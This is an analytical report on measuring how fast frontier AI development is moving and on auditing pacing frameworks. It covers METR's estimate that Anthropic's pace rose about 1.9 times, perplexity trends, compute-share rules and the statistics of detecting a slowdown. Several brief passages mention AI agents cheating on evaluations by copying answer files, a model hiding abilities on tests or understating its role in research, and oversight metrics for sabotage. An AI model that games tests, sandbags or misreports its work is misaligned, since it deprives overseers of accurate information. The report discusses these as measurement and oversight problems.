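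*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, covers public models' ability to speed up AI research. According to its full title, these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure".

The human times are uncertain too. METR treats the average time of the people who succeeded at a task as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with more realistic assumptions. Counting the people who tried and failed raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that affects all models alike moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope.

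A pacing framework should therefore rely more on the growth rate of the time horizon than on its level. A rule that takes effect at a horizon of 40 hours could start a year early or late depending on who the human testers were. A rule based on the doubling time would be much less sensitive to that choice. ErnestScribbler points out that the way METR assigned tasks could still bias the growth rate. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its best testers, the recorded times for those tasks are too short, and models have improved faster than the chart suggests.

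The growth rate also depends on which years and success rate an analyst chooses. *METR Time Horizons* (2026), a post about METR's January revision, puts the doubling time since 2024 at about 3.5 months, compared with 7 months in the original study. That is roughly tenfold growth a year instead of threefold. Commenters pointed out that Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was surprisingly long at a 50% success rate but close to the existing trend at 80%, and one cited a METR researcher who suspected noise in the recent 50% figures.

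The technology writer Ramez Naam objects more broadly in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that benchmark tasks are tidier than real work and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons. If real horizons were always a tenth of the measured ones, the doubling time would be unaffected, but Naam claims that the proportional gap is growing. He writes that OpenAI's internal horizon at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. If he is right, the chart overstates how fast horizons are growing as well as how long they are.

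### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The fullest attempt yet to measure one developer's pace is METR's assessment of Anthropic, carried out from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. METR held about 15 interviews and examined training compute, headcount, the use of AI and benchmark scores for unreleased models. It also saw measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, and forecasts for a future model, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

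METR's central estimate is an acceleration of 1.9 times. METR calculated this by fitting one line to Anthropic's AECI scores from before October 2025 and another to the scores since then, and comparing their slopes. The dispute over whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold stems from this estimate.

The 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in the fit. According to the summary that uncutnews.ch reproduces, most of the METR staff on the project came to think that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They disagreed among themselves and would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

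METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. Compute that grows by the same factor every year can still contribute a great deal to progress without speeding it up.

METR credited AI with about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought that other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. At 80%, the pace without the additional use of AI would be 1.18 times the old one instead of 1.9 times, so the speed-up from AI is about 1.6 (1.9 ÷ 1.18). If AI's share were only half, the speed-up would be 1.3. Neither figure is the full AI research speed-up, because the old pace already includes the help Anthropic's researchers got from AI before October 2025.

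METR gave three reasons why it might be overstating the acceleration:

- It may have given too little weight to causes other than AI.
- The AECI concentrates on tasks with answers that a program or a language model can check, and progress on messier work may be slower.
- Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low, or its earlier scores may have understated its progress.

It also gave three reasons why it might be understating it:

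- Some growth rates seem to have risen again recently, and a straight line since October 2025 averages this out.
- Further automation of research could speed up progress again.
- The AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than models' effects in the real world.

An error in an old score can distort a comparison of pace twice, because it raises the gain in one period and lowers it in the other. Suppose Anthropic's best score rose by 24 points in the 19 months to October 2025 and by 29 points in the following year. The pace would have risen from about 15 points a year to 29, a ratio of 1.9. If Anthropic had tested its October 2025 model carelessly and the correct score was three points higher, the earlier gain would be 27 points and the later one 26, and the ratio would fall to 1.5.

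### How the choice of data changes the answer

Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when it analysed the scores in other reasonable ways. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR said the difference might arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

Unreleased models account for part of the disagreement. METR's chart includes three, which The Indian Express lists as Model 2 (training ended in July), Model 3 (August to September) and Model 4 (September to October). They are the main evidence against a single jump at Claude Mythos.

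In *dprkay's Shortform*, LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart several ways to see how much depended on the way it was drawn. dprkay found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate fits the data quite well, and agrees with METR that a jump alone doesn't. The post notes that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 share dates with public models and differ from them by only 1.6 or 1.7 points, about three weeks of progress at the new rate. If these are versions of the same underlying models, as dprkay suspects, the chart contains fewer independent data points than it appears to.

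These readings imply different gains over the next year. If the old pace was 15 points a year, a jump alone implies another 15 points, a jump with faster growth about 24, and METR's steeper line about 28. Another year of scores would largely settle which reading is right, provided that they included the internal models.

Epoch's scores for the best public models have risen steadily by about 14 to 16 points a year. This is consistent with METR's main estimate, because Epoch's series covers only released models, from every developer, while METR's estimate covers both released and unreleased models from Anthropic alone. Anthropic could have accelerated by catching up with its rivals while the frontier rose no faster, or the whole industry could have accelerated internally without releasing the resulting models.

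For a framework judged on released models, the delay between training and release is critical. Let d be how far the best public model lags behind the best internal one, in time. If d stays at four months, the public scores will reveal an acceleration four months late. If d grows, they may not reveal it at all:

public pace = internal pace × (1 − rate at which d grows).

For an internal pace of 28.5 points a year to look like 15, d has to grow by about 5.7 months every year. A developer couldn't keep this up for long without losing a lot of sales, but doing so for one year might be enough to get through a review of the framework. Longer safety tests before release would have the same effect, even if the developer didn't intend to deceive anyone.

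### What perplexity adds

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published a different kind of series in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). The paper argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". One gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". After doing this for every token in the test text, one takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages them:

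log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token, given the text before it).

Perplexity is e raised to the log-perplexity, and lower is better. A log-perplexity of 0.99 means a perplexity of 2.7, so the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice among 2.7 equally likely tokens.

OpenAI tested 13 of its base models (models that have only been pretrained) on code from its internal codebase that it had kept out of their training. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI says it saw transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics emerge at scores below 0.8, and a model at about 0.76 began to answer long-standing mathematical questions.

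Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fit two straight lines to these values in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the old rate and less than six months at the new one. But the second line is based on less than a year of models.

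A sevenfold acceleration in log-perplexity doesn't mean a sevenfold acceleration in capability. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar log-perplexity, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. GPT-5.2 is far more capable because of what OpenAI did after pretraining, especially training models to reason at length before answering. Anyone judging the pace by perplexity alone would have thought OpenAI's progress almost stopped between 2023 and 2025.

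Part of the change may also come from the measurement. Thezvi reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI progress, worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact. OpenAI admits that it tested the models on a small amount of text. It also changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Suppose an old tokenizer cuts a passage into 300 tokens and a new one cuts it into 250. If a model's total loss on the passage is 270 with either tokenizer, its loss per token is 0.90 with the old one and 1.08 with the new one. If OpenAI didn't correct for this, the new tokenizer could have hidden some of the progress before 2026 and made the later fall look more sudden.

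Dividing the loss by the number of bytes removes this problem, and Microsoft has suggested this measure for comparisons between companies. Microsoft could already compare its MAI-2 base model directly with OpenAI's, because MAI-2 uses the same tokenizer and OpenAI let Microsoft use the same test text. MAI-2 scored 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Perplexity also depends on the text used to measure it. Raschka expects some future gains to come from deciding how much code to include in the training data. A model trained on more code will predict code better, perhaps without improving much at anything else. If a limit on perplexity applied only to code, a developer could comply by training on less code.

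Still, perplexity has some advantages over benchmarks. A developer can measure it during a training run, so a limit could take effect before the model is finished. It has no answer key to leak and no pass mark. It also reflects smaller improvements, whereas a benchmark of 50 problems can't register anything less than one more problem solved.

Free Press Journal reports that Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based partly on perplexity, and not to cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a stated milestone. Such a limit would be a threshold in the full sense, but nobody knows which level is dangerous. Pachocki expects new abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70 but says OpenAI doesn't know what they will be.

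He also concedes that the floor, the error that even a perfect model would make because some of the text is unpredictable, is unknown. If the floor is 0.60, a model that lowers the error from 0.80 to 0.70 halves the avoidable part, and a successor that lowers it from 0.70 to 0.65 halves it again. On a chart, the second step is half as large, so a regulator might mistake it for a slowdown.

OpenAI attributes its acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation. METR reached nearly the opposite conclusion about Anthropic. If both are right, a rule limiting the use of AI in research would slow Anthropic much more than OpenAI. However, OpenAI was explaining its own figures, while METR examined Anthropic's figures from outside. Anthropic had not published a comparable series by late November. thezvi thinks securities law may make publishing one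 difficult until 14 December, when the quiet period after Anthropic's share sale ends.

### How benchmarks fail

Saturation is the most familiar way benchmarks fail. Once models get nearly everything right, their scores stop rising even if the models keep improving, so progress seems to slow. A high score also doesn't mean that the underlying problem is solved. Second Thoughts notes that by 2018, language models had beaten humans on a reading comprehension test but were still useless for most tasks.

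If test questions or close copies of them get into a model's training data, its scores rise without a matching rise in ability. In 2024, researchers at the data company Scale AI wrote roughly a thousand new school mathematics problems to match a popular public set. Some models scored several percentage points lower on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly memorised the old ones. The leading models did about as well on both sets.

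A change in test conditions can look like a change in the model. In January 2026, METR added longer tasks to its suite and removed flawed ones. Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon rose from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes, although the model was the same. More computing time, better tools or extra attempts can also raise a score. If an evaluator makes such a change after testing one model and before testing the next, the scores will overstate the improvement between them.

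Cheating has become a serious problem for scoring because capable agents often find ways to pass a test without doing the task. For example, an agent might find the file with the expected answers and copy them. The score then depends on how the evaluator counts such attempts.

Suppose a model attempts 20 long tasks, solves 8 honestly, cheats on 6 and fails 6. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 57% if those six tasks are left out. With a curve as flat as Claude Opus 4.5's, going from 40% to 70% would multiply the horizon by more than eight. None of the three rates is clearly right. An agent that cheats might have been able to do the task properly, and its cheating may be a better sign of danger than an honest success. But if an evaluator changes its rule between models, part of the measured difference between them will come from the rule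 change.

### What a sound measure would need

A framework needs a measure that stays the same while the models change. The evaluator should write its own tasks and keep them private. Running a test on a developer's computers exposes the tasks, so the contract should forbid the developer from storing them or training on them, and the evaluator should replace some of them each round.

The evaluator should keep tools, time limits and the number of attempts fixed. When it has to change them, it should retest several older models under both the old and the new conditions. If all the models gain about four points, for example, the evaluator can subtract four from the new scores. If the stronger models gain more, it should start a new series instead of joining the new scores to the old ones. It should also publish a separate score with the best tools available, because testing under fixed conditions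 may understate what a model can now do.

The evaluator needs access to every frontier model when training ends, including models the developer never intends to release. It should also fix the schedule, the baseline period, the formula and the rule for handling cheating before it sees any results. Otherwise, someone could pick the method that gives the answer they want. For Anthropic, reasonable choices gave results ranging from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling of the pace.

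Even a measure like this has limited precision. Suppose an evaluator scores the best internal model every three months, and each score is typically wrong by two points. After a year, the evaluator has five scores and can estimate the pace with a standard error of about 2.5 points a year. A fall from 28.5 points a year to 15 would be clear. After only three months, with two scores, the standard error would be about 11 points a year, and the same fall could easily be due to chance. Anthropic's 14-day wait would slow progress by about 7% in the earlier calculation, or only 2 points a year. A full year of testing probably couldn't distinguish that from no effect.

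## Measuring pace from compute, staff and the use of AI in research

A modest slowdown may take a year to show up in capability scores, but a developer's records can show within weeks whether it has moved chips or staff away from building better models. Records of inputs to development, such as chips, staff and AI assistance, are good evidence of compliance with a framework's rules, but much weaker evidence of the framework's effect on how fast capabilities advance.

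A developer can comply with a rule that doesn't slow it down. If a rule limits capability research to half of a developer's compute, and the developer would have used only 40% anyway, an auditor will correctly report that it complied. A rule can also slow down a developer that breaks it. Suppose the limit is 5%, and the developer secretly uses 15% but would have used 50% without the rule. It has far exceeded the limit, but it is still developing more slowly than it would have.

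Auditors can also miss an acceleration by tracking the wrong input. Anthropic's pace roughly doubled, and METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, so an auditor who checked only that growth would have missed the change.

### A rule for dividing up compute

AI Futures Project has proposed a rule that sets minimum shares for how developers use their compute. For example, developers might have to use at least 70% to run models for outside customers and at least 25% for published safety research. That would leave at most 5% for improving capabilities, including training, experiments and any AI that helps the researchers. The large customer share would let developers keep earning money, and raising it to 100% would amount to a pause.

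Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute and has been using 60 of them to improve capabilities. The rule cuts this to 5, a twelfth of the old amount. But because the limit is a percentage, the amount allowed grows with the developer's total compute. If that total triples every year, 5% of it will reach 60 units after about 27 months. A developer that merged with a large cloud company could reach 60 much sooner. AI Futures Project would have the government measure capabilities and adjust the percentages, which would help, though a limit on the absolute amount would deal with growth more directly.

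An auditor would need to check four things:

1. The developer has declared all its chips, including rented ones.
2. The customer share really serves outside customers.
3. The developer isn't using that share to make training data for itself.
4. The developer has published the safety research.

Bills help verify the customer share. If a developer claims to use 70 units for customers, but the answers it billed for would take only 60, the missing 10 units are twice its allowance for capabilities. The third check is there because a friendly company could buy access to the model, generate training data with it and sell the data back. AI Futures Project would therefore forbid developers from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' data.

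For the fourth check, the auditor mainly has to confirm that the results and code are public, as the publication rule requires. This is much easier than judging whether research is for safety or capability. An experiment that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may improve both, and a regulator would know less about it than the developer does. A developer could still use its safety share for capability research, but it would pay the full cost and give the benefit to its competitors. For example, spending $100 million to find a training method would be a poor investment if every rival could use it the same day.

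If safety researchers had to publish everything, they might avoid working with the developer's best models and code, which would make their results less relevant. AI Futures Project would allow some exceptions agreed in advance, such as code that reveals a model's architecture, and let auditors approve others. It would start with a safety share of about 5%, low enough to do little harm if developers used all of it for capabilities, and raise it once the arrangement worked. However, any published capability result would also help developers the framework doesn't cover.

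A developer could follow the rule fully and still advance. It could use training data stored beforehand, and its researchers could find more efficient methods, as they could under a full pause. If efficiency tripled in a year, the 5% share of compute would achieve as much as 15% did before. Much of that gain might have happened without the rule, so the rule could still have slowed the developer. But the compute records wouldn't show by how much. Safety work may also produce capability gains, which AI Futures Project counts in its model as another 5% of compute. In the example, capability research would then fall to a sixth of its old level instead of a twelfth.

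Anthropic has published one comparable figure. In the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, it used about 6% of its AI research compute for safety. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) describes this as work such as alignment, interpretability and evaluations. If research took half of Anthropic's total compute, safety work would have used 3% of the total, and a 25% minimum would require more than eight times as much. But Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports Anthropic's caution that safety research can take a lot of time without using much compute. A high minimum might therefore lead developers to run large, wasteful experiments just to meet it.

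### Checking what the chips are doing

Developers already track their compute to control costs and plan large runs, so auditors can begin with those records. Suppose a developer labels 2% of its compute as customer service but uses it for capability research. That would raise capability research from 5% to 7% of the total, an increase of 40%. If an auditor examined 150 randomly chosen chip-hours (one chip working for one hour), there would be about a 95% chance that the sample would include at least one mislabelled hour. Sampling by job would be much less likely to catch the mislabelling, because one large training run might be a single entry among thousands of small ones.

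This assumes that the records are complete and that the auditor can recognise what a job was for. Interviews help with both. AI Futures Project thinks staff interviews and whistleblower protections might be enough if penalties were harsh, but would prefer auditors with extensive internal access as well.

| Method | What it can show | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Records, interviews and auditors on site | What the developer says each job was for, and whether staff agree | Usable now |
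| Software attestation | Which program ran on a chip | Commercial chips support it, but using it to verify pacing is a proposal |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | That a stated computation took place, without revealing its data | Far too costly for whole frontier training runs |
| Network taps | How much data moves between machines, and in what pattern | The basic equipment exists, but a secure version for verifying AI rules does not |
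| Chips converted to serve models only | That a data centre can't practically train a frontier model | Projected |

Attestation relies on a secret key that the manufacturer builds into a processor. The processor computes a digital fingerprint of the program it has loaded and signs the fingerprint with the key. An outsider then checks that the fingerprint belongs to an approved program. Nvidia's AI chips have supported a form of this since the H100. But attestation doesn't show what the program is being used for. A program approved for answering customers' questions could also answer those of the developer's own researchers, so auditors would still need to check who was using it.

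AI Futures Project expects that developers would find software methods hard to defeat without physically tampering with machines in their own data centres, and it considers such tampering unlikely. But in 2025, a physical attack called TEE.fail extracted keys that such systems depend on, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. Seals, cameras and surprise inspections would make tampering harder to hide.

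Chips training one large model together usually exchange far more data across a data centre than chips answering separate customers. An inspector could use network taps to look for that pattern without reading the model. Reinforcement learning makes the difference less clear, because the model spends much of its training time generating answers, as it would for customers. Taps used carelessly could also expose customers' private data.

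AI Futures Project thinks government-backed auditors would be enough within the United States. An agreement between countries would need stronger hardware checks, because a state can tamper with equipment or interfere with its supply more easily than a company can. It would also have to deal with "dark compute" (chips that no inspector knows about), and none of the methods in the table can verify an undeclared data centre.

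### Metrics for the use of AI in research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argued that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside AI developers. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposed 14 metrics for collecting that evidence.

| Kind of metric | What developers or outsiders would measure | Main difficulty |
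|---|---|---|
| Experiments | AI's scores on research tasks; how people, AI and mixed teams compare; whether oversight catches sabotage; misaligned behaviour; the compute needed for a fixed level of performance | Tests differ from real research |
| Surveys | Staff views on their productivity; AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Answers are subjective |
| Records of daily work | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI's work; AI's attempts to subvert research | Defects and subversion can escape notice |
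| Company data | The number of researchers and the spread of their performance; the division of compute; compute's share of research spending; what AI may do without approval | Other causes can change the figures |

Staff numbers are especially hard to interpret on their own. A developer might cut its research staff because it was slowing down or because AI could do their work. It might also hire more people as automation advanced, because the tasks AI couldn't do would hold up everything else.

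Compute's share of research spending has a similar problem. If a developer spends $4 billion on compute and $1 billion on staff and other costs, the share is 80%. If the price of compute halves and nothing else changes, the share drops to 67%, even though AI is doing as much of the research as before.

How researchers spend their time is more revealing. If they move from writing code to directing AI and checking its work, AI has probably taken over some of the coding. Software could record their activity automatically, but employees might reasonably object to a program that watched their screens.

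Chan and colleagues warn that many of the metrics lag behind events and may be far from proportional to progress. The formula given earlier for the AI research speed-up illustrates the second problem. Suppose AI does its share of the work 100 times as fast, and the rest must be done separately at the original speed. Automating half the work roughly doubles the overall speed. Going from 90% to 99% raises it from about 9 times the original speed to about 50. A regulator who watched the percentage might be more alarmed by the first 50 points than by these 9, which increase the speed far more.

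The developer would also collect most of this data itself, and Chan and colleagues note that a developer might understate automation for fear of government intervention. A pacing framework would strengthen that incentive. Chan and colleagues suggest that outside organisations check the results or collect the data themselves, and that governments set up confidential reporting for sensitive figures such as the division of compute. They mention industry-wide totals as one option. Totals would protect developers' secrets, but they couldn't show which developer had broken a rule.

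### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic published its own measure, the R&D Automation Index, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026). The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large pieces of a task under close direction. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

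By this measure, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that at AL5, AI would identify a problem, work out what to do, and develop, test and deploy a solution without human involvement.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from a sample of its July internal records, including Slack messages. It organised them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model then assigned the automation levels.

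The method's greatest weakness is that it uses Claude both to investigate and to grade. If Claude tends to mistake close human direction for light supervision, it may do so at both stages. A constant error would affect the trend less than the level, but changing the grader could create an apparent trend by itself. A model that would hide an ability on a test might also understate its role in the research.

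Outside evaluators could check the ratings with modest effort. If they rated 100 tasks drawn at random and found that Claude led 26 of them, the margin of error would be about 9 percentage points either way, small enough to distinguish 26% from 10% but not from 30%. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators monitor the index.

Even an index with perfect ratings wouldn't measure pace. A task that used to need frequent correction and now needs only supervision moves from AL3 to AL4, whether this saves an hour or a month. The share that Claude leads rose more than 26-fold in six months, but nobody suggests that Anthropic's pace rose by a similar factor. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports one reason, which is that human review became the bottleneck as Claude produced more code.

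Anthropic expects its figures to change if developers coordinate on pacing, but it is hard to predict whether the index would rise or fall. A ban on using new models for research would probably lower it. A limit on compute might raise it, if the company responded by dropping the experiments that needed the most human attention.

### Why researchers misjudge their own speed

Surveying researchers is the simplest way to find out whether AI speeds up their work, but their answers can be wrong even about the direction of the effect. In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, randomly allowing or forbidding AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), yet the developers believed it had saved them time. According to METR, they overestimated its effect by about 40 percentage points on average. In May, METR (2026) cited such evidence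 as one reason for criticising Anthropic's staff survey.

The slowdown itself is out of date because those developers used AI from early 2025. METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, including 10 from the first, and over 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) reported that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI and took the new developers 4% less. Both confidence intervals included zero.

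METR considers even these results unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join the trial, and 30% to 50% of those who did join said they had kept some tasks out of it. One said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours without it. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. Some participants also ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

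Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours without AI. AI cuts three of them to 1 hour each and the other seven to 9 hours each, which reduces the total from 100 hours to 66, a saving of 34%. If the developer leaves the three tasks that benefit most out of the trial, the measured saving is only 10%, from 70 hours to 63. Such a trial will tend to underestimate the benefit of AI by more as AI becomes more useful.

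Surveys avoid this problem and can be useful if they ask the right question. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers, academics and founders. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI, but the medians for three questions about the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2 times. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for things they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with. For example, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but it might add little to the project.

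METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. METR suggests that AI companies ask about value instead of speed, and put the questions to managers or people who study productivity. Managers may judge more soberly, though under a pacing framework they would have more reason to give a convenient answer.

Even if the survey answers are accurate, how much a productivity gain speeds up overall progress is disputed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* challenges Anthropic's claim that doubling overall progress would take a roughly 40-fold productivity gain, about ten times the gain it observed. Redwood Research guesses that speeding up the researchers' work about 5 times would be enough. If overall pace rises as a fixed power of the researchers' speed, a fourfold gain makes progress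 1.3 times as fast on Anthropic's assumption and 1.8 times as fast on Redwood Research's. The same survey result could therefore put a company far below a threshold of 2 or close to it.

### Which inputs are worth monitoring

Auditors should measure compute first, because they can check it against chips and bills, and a regulator can limit it directly. They need the total across every data centre the developer owns or rents, and the percentages used for customers, safety and capabilities. Those percentages show whether the developer has kept a rule like AI Futures Project's. The compute the developer uses to run its own research agents gives an early sign that AI is taking over more of the research.

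An automation index is worth having if people check a sample of the ratings. Records of researchers' time would help show where the bottlenecks are. Staff numbers and spending are easy to collect but mainly useful for explaining changes in the other figures. Surveys are best for learning what records can't show, such as what would hold up research if writing code took no time.

Suppose a developer's compute for capability research falls by 80% in a year, while the share of research that AI leads rises from 26% to 60%. The loss of compute should slow the developer's progress and the greater use of AI should speed it up, but nobody has a reliable formula for combining the two effects. Only capability scores for the developer's internal models could show the net result.

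Those scores wouldn't show how easily the developer could speed up again. If the rule lapsed, the developer could return its chips to capability research within days and, with AI now leading most of the work, advance faster than it ever had. Regulators would see this risk only if they had kept monitoring the developer's compute, staff and use of AI in research while the scores looked reassuring.

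## Telling whether the framework caused a slowdown, and at what cost

Suppose capability scores for every internal model show the pace of progress falling from 28 points a year to 20 after a framework takes effect. The cause may be the framework, but it may also be a chip shortage, delays in connecting data centres to the power grid, more cautious investors, or a security incident that would have made any developer stop and check its systems. A medical researcher could test a treatment by comparing many treated patients with many untreated ones, but there is only one AI frontier, and nobody can observe it with and without the framework in the same year.

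Researchers therefore need to estimate how AI development would have gone that year without the framework. They can base the estimate on the earlier trend, forecasts made before the framework began, developers outside it, or developers that have yet to join.

### Designs for isolating the cause

The simplest way to test for a slowdown is to extend the trend line from before the framework began and compare later scores with it. This works only if the old pace would have continued without the framework, which is doubtful when AI is speeding up its own development.

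The timing of a framework can also make its effect look larger than it is. Governments tend to act after an alarming burst of progress. If the burst was partly luck, such as two strong models finishing in the same month, the pace would have fallen anyway. Developers may also rush to start large runs before a limit takes effect. Suppose a developer that normally gains 15 points a year moves three points of progress from the framework's first year to the year before. Its measured pace falls from 18 points a year to 12, a drop of a third, but at the end of those two years its models are as capable as they would have been without the framework.

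A comparison with outsiders can remove shocks that hit everyone:

effect = change in pace inside the framework − change in pace outside it.

If the pace falls by 10 points a year at companies inside the framework and by 3 at those outside, where only the chip shortage affects it, the framework's estimated effect is a fall of 7 points a year. This assumes that the pace would have changed equally in both groups without the framework. But METR's estimates of acceleration, 1.9 times for Anthropic and 1.4 times for all developers together, suggest that companies were already diverging before any of them promised to slow down.

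The method also works only if the framework doesn't affect outsiders, but outsiders learn from insiders. For example, they can distil a rival's model, which means training their own on its answers. OpenAI's *Security* page lists a post from 30 September 2026 about disrupting a coordinated campaign to do this. Suppose a framework cuts the insiders' pace by 10 points a year, and outsiders lose 6 because they have weaker models to copy. The formula then gives an effect of 4 rather than 10. If outsiders gain 4 by hiring the insiders' staff and renting their chips, it gives 14. An evaluator could look for outsiders that copy little, but companies that copy have good reason to hide it.

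Forecasts can account for acceleration and for data centres already under construction. Before the framework starts, forecasters register what they expect the best internal model to score a year later, once assuming the framework and once assuming none. This method depends on the forecasters being accurate and really imagining a world without the framework. Suppose they expect a gain of 24 points without it, and the actual gain is 16. If their forecasts are typically wrong by 5 points, the 8-point gap is some evidence that the framework slowed progress, but an unusually bad forecast could also explain it. There are also few past years on which to test the forecasters' accuracy.

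A developer's own schedule is a more precise forecast for a single run than a model of the whole industry. For example, the schedule is enough to show that Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks. But runs also start late for ordinary reasons. If a company's runs usually start three weeks late, a deliberate decision to slow down may account for only half of a six-week delay. Companies could submit their schedules to an evaluator every quarter and give a reason for each change. The evaluator would have to watch for unrealistically early dates, which would make later delays look longer.

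With staggered entry, developers join at different times in a random order. A chip shortage would slow all of them in the same month, whereas the framework should slow each one after its own entry date. This comparison assumes that developers still waiting to join carry on as normal, but they would have months of notice and a strong reason to hurry, and they could copy those that had already joined.

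There are also very few developers to stagger. Three can join in only six possible orders, so even if the framework had no effect, there is a one-in-six chance that the results would fit the true order best. With five developers there are 120 orders, and the chance falls below 1%. If companies volunteered instead of drawing lots, the most cautious would probably join first, and they might have slowed down anyway.

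A company could run a smaller version of this experiment on itself. Anthropic's 14-day wait covers every new model that advances the frontier, so the company has no similar model without a wait for comparison. It could keep that minimum and randomly assign half of its research teams to wait 28 days. The difference in output between the two groups would show how much the extra 14 days slow a team down, though the effect would be harder to measure if teams shared results.

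### How soon a slowdown would show

Even if an evaluator knew what the pace would have been, measuring the actual pace would take time. Suppose a new frontier model appears about every seven weeks and each score typically lies 1.5 index points from the trend line. The standard error of the fitted slope is

standard error = s / √(Σ(t − t̄)²),

where s is the scatter, t is the date of each model in years, and t̄ is the average date. Four models spread evenly over six months lie 0.25, 0.083, 0.083 and 0.25 years from their average date. The squares of those distances add up to 0.139, so the standard error is 1.5 / √0.139, or about 4 points a year.

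| Time since the framework began | Models scored | Standard error, points a year | Halving the pace, in standard errors | Cutting it by 20%, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4 | 4.0 | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| 1 year | 8 | 1.6 | 4.6 | 1.9 |
| 2 years | 15 | 0.6 | 12 | 4.8 |

The last two columns assume a pace of 15 points a year without the framework, so halving it removes 7.5 points a year and a 20% cut removes 3. Researchers usually want a difference of at least two standard errors before they call a result clear. By that standard, an evaluator would miss a halving at six months, or a 20% cut at one year, slightly more than half the time.

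The example optimistically assumes that the framework takes full effect on the first day and that the errors in different scores are independent, although successive models often share a base and may share its errors. It also assumes that the evaluator knows the scatter in advance. If the evaluator had to estimate it from the first four models, the 95% margin of error would be about ±17 points a year, which is larger than the pace itself.

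The most important assumption is that the pace without the framework is known to be 15. If that pace could have been anything from 15 to 28.5, an observed pace of 15 is compatible with any slowdown from zero to 47%. Scoring more models doesn't narrow that range. A legislature that reviews a framework after six months should therefore ask whether developers complied, and assess the framework's effect later.

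### The pauses of 2026

The pauses at OpenAI were far too short to show up in such scores. At 15 points a year, two weeks without progress would reduce the gain by about 0.6 points and 11 days by about 0.5, both well within the scatter. The companies' records would be more revealing.

| Step in 2026 | Record that could show an effect |
|---|---|
| OpenAI halts some reinforcement learning for two weeks, reported in August | The original schedule, and what the chips did instead |
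| OpenAI holds its largest planned run until 28 August | The date on which it would otherwise have started |
| OpenAI stops training its most capable models for 11 days from 20 September | Dates on which later models finished, compared with earlier plans |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra in September | Internal scores and training dates for GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 |
| Anthropic pauses higher-risk training environments for several weeks, reported in August | Those environments' share of training, and what replaced them |
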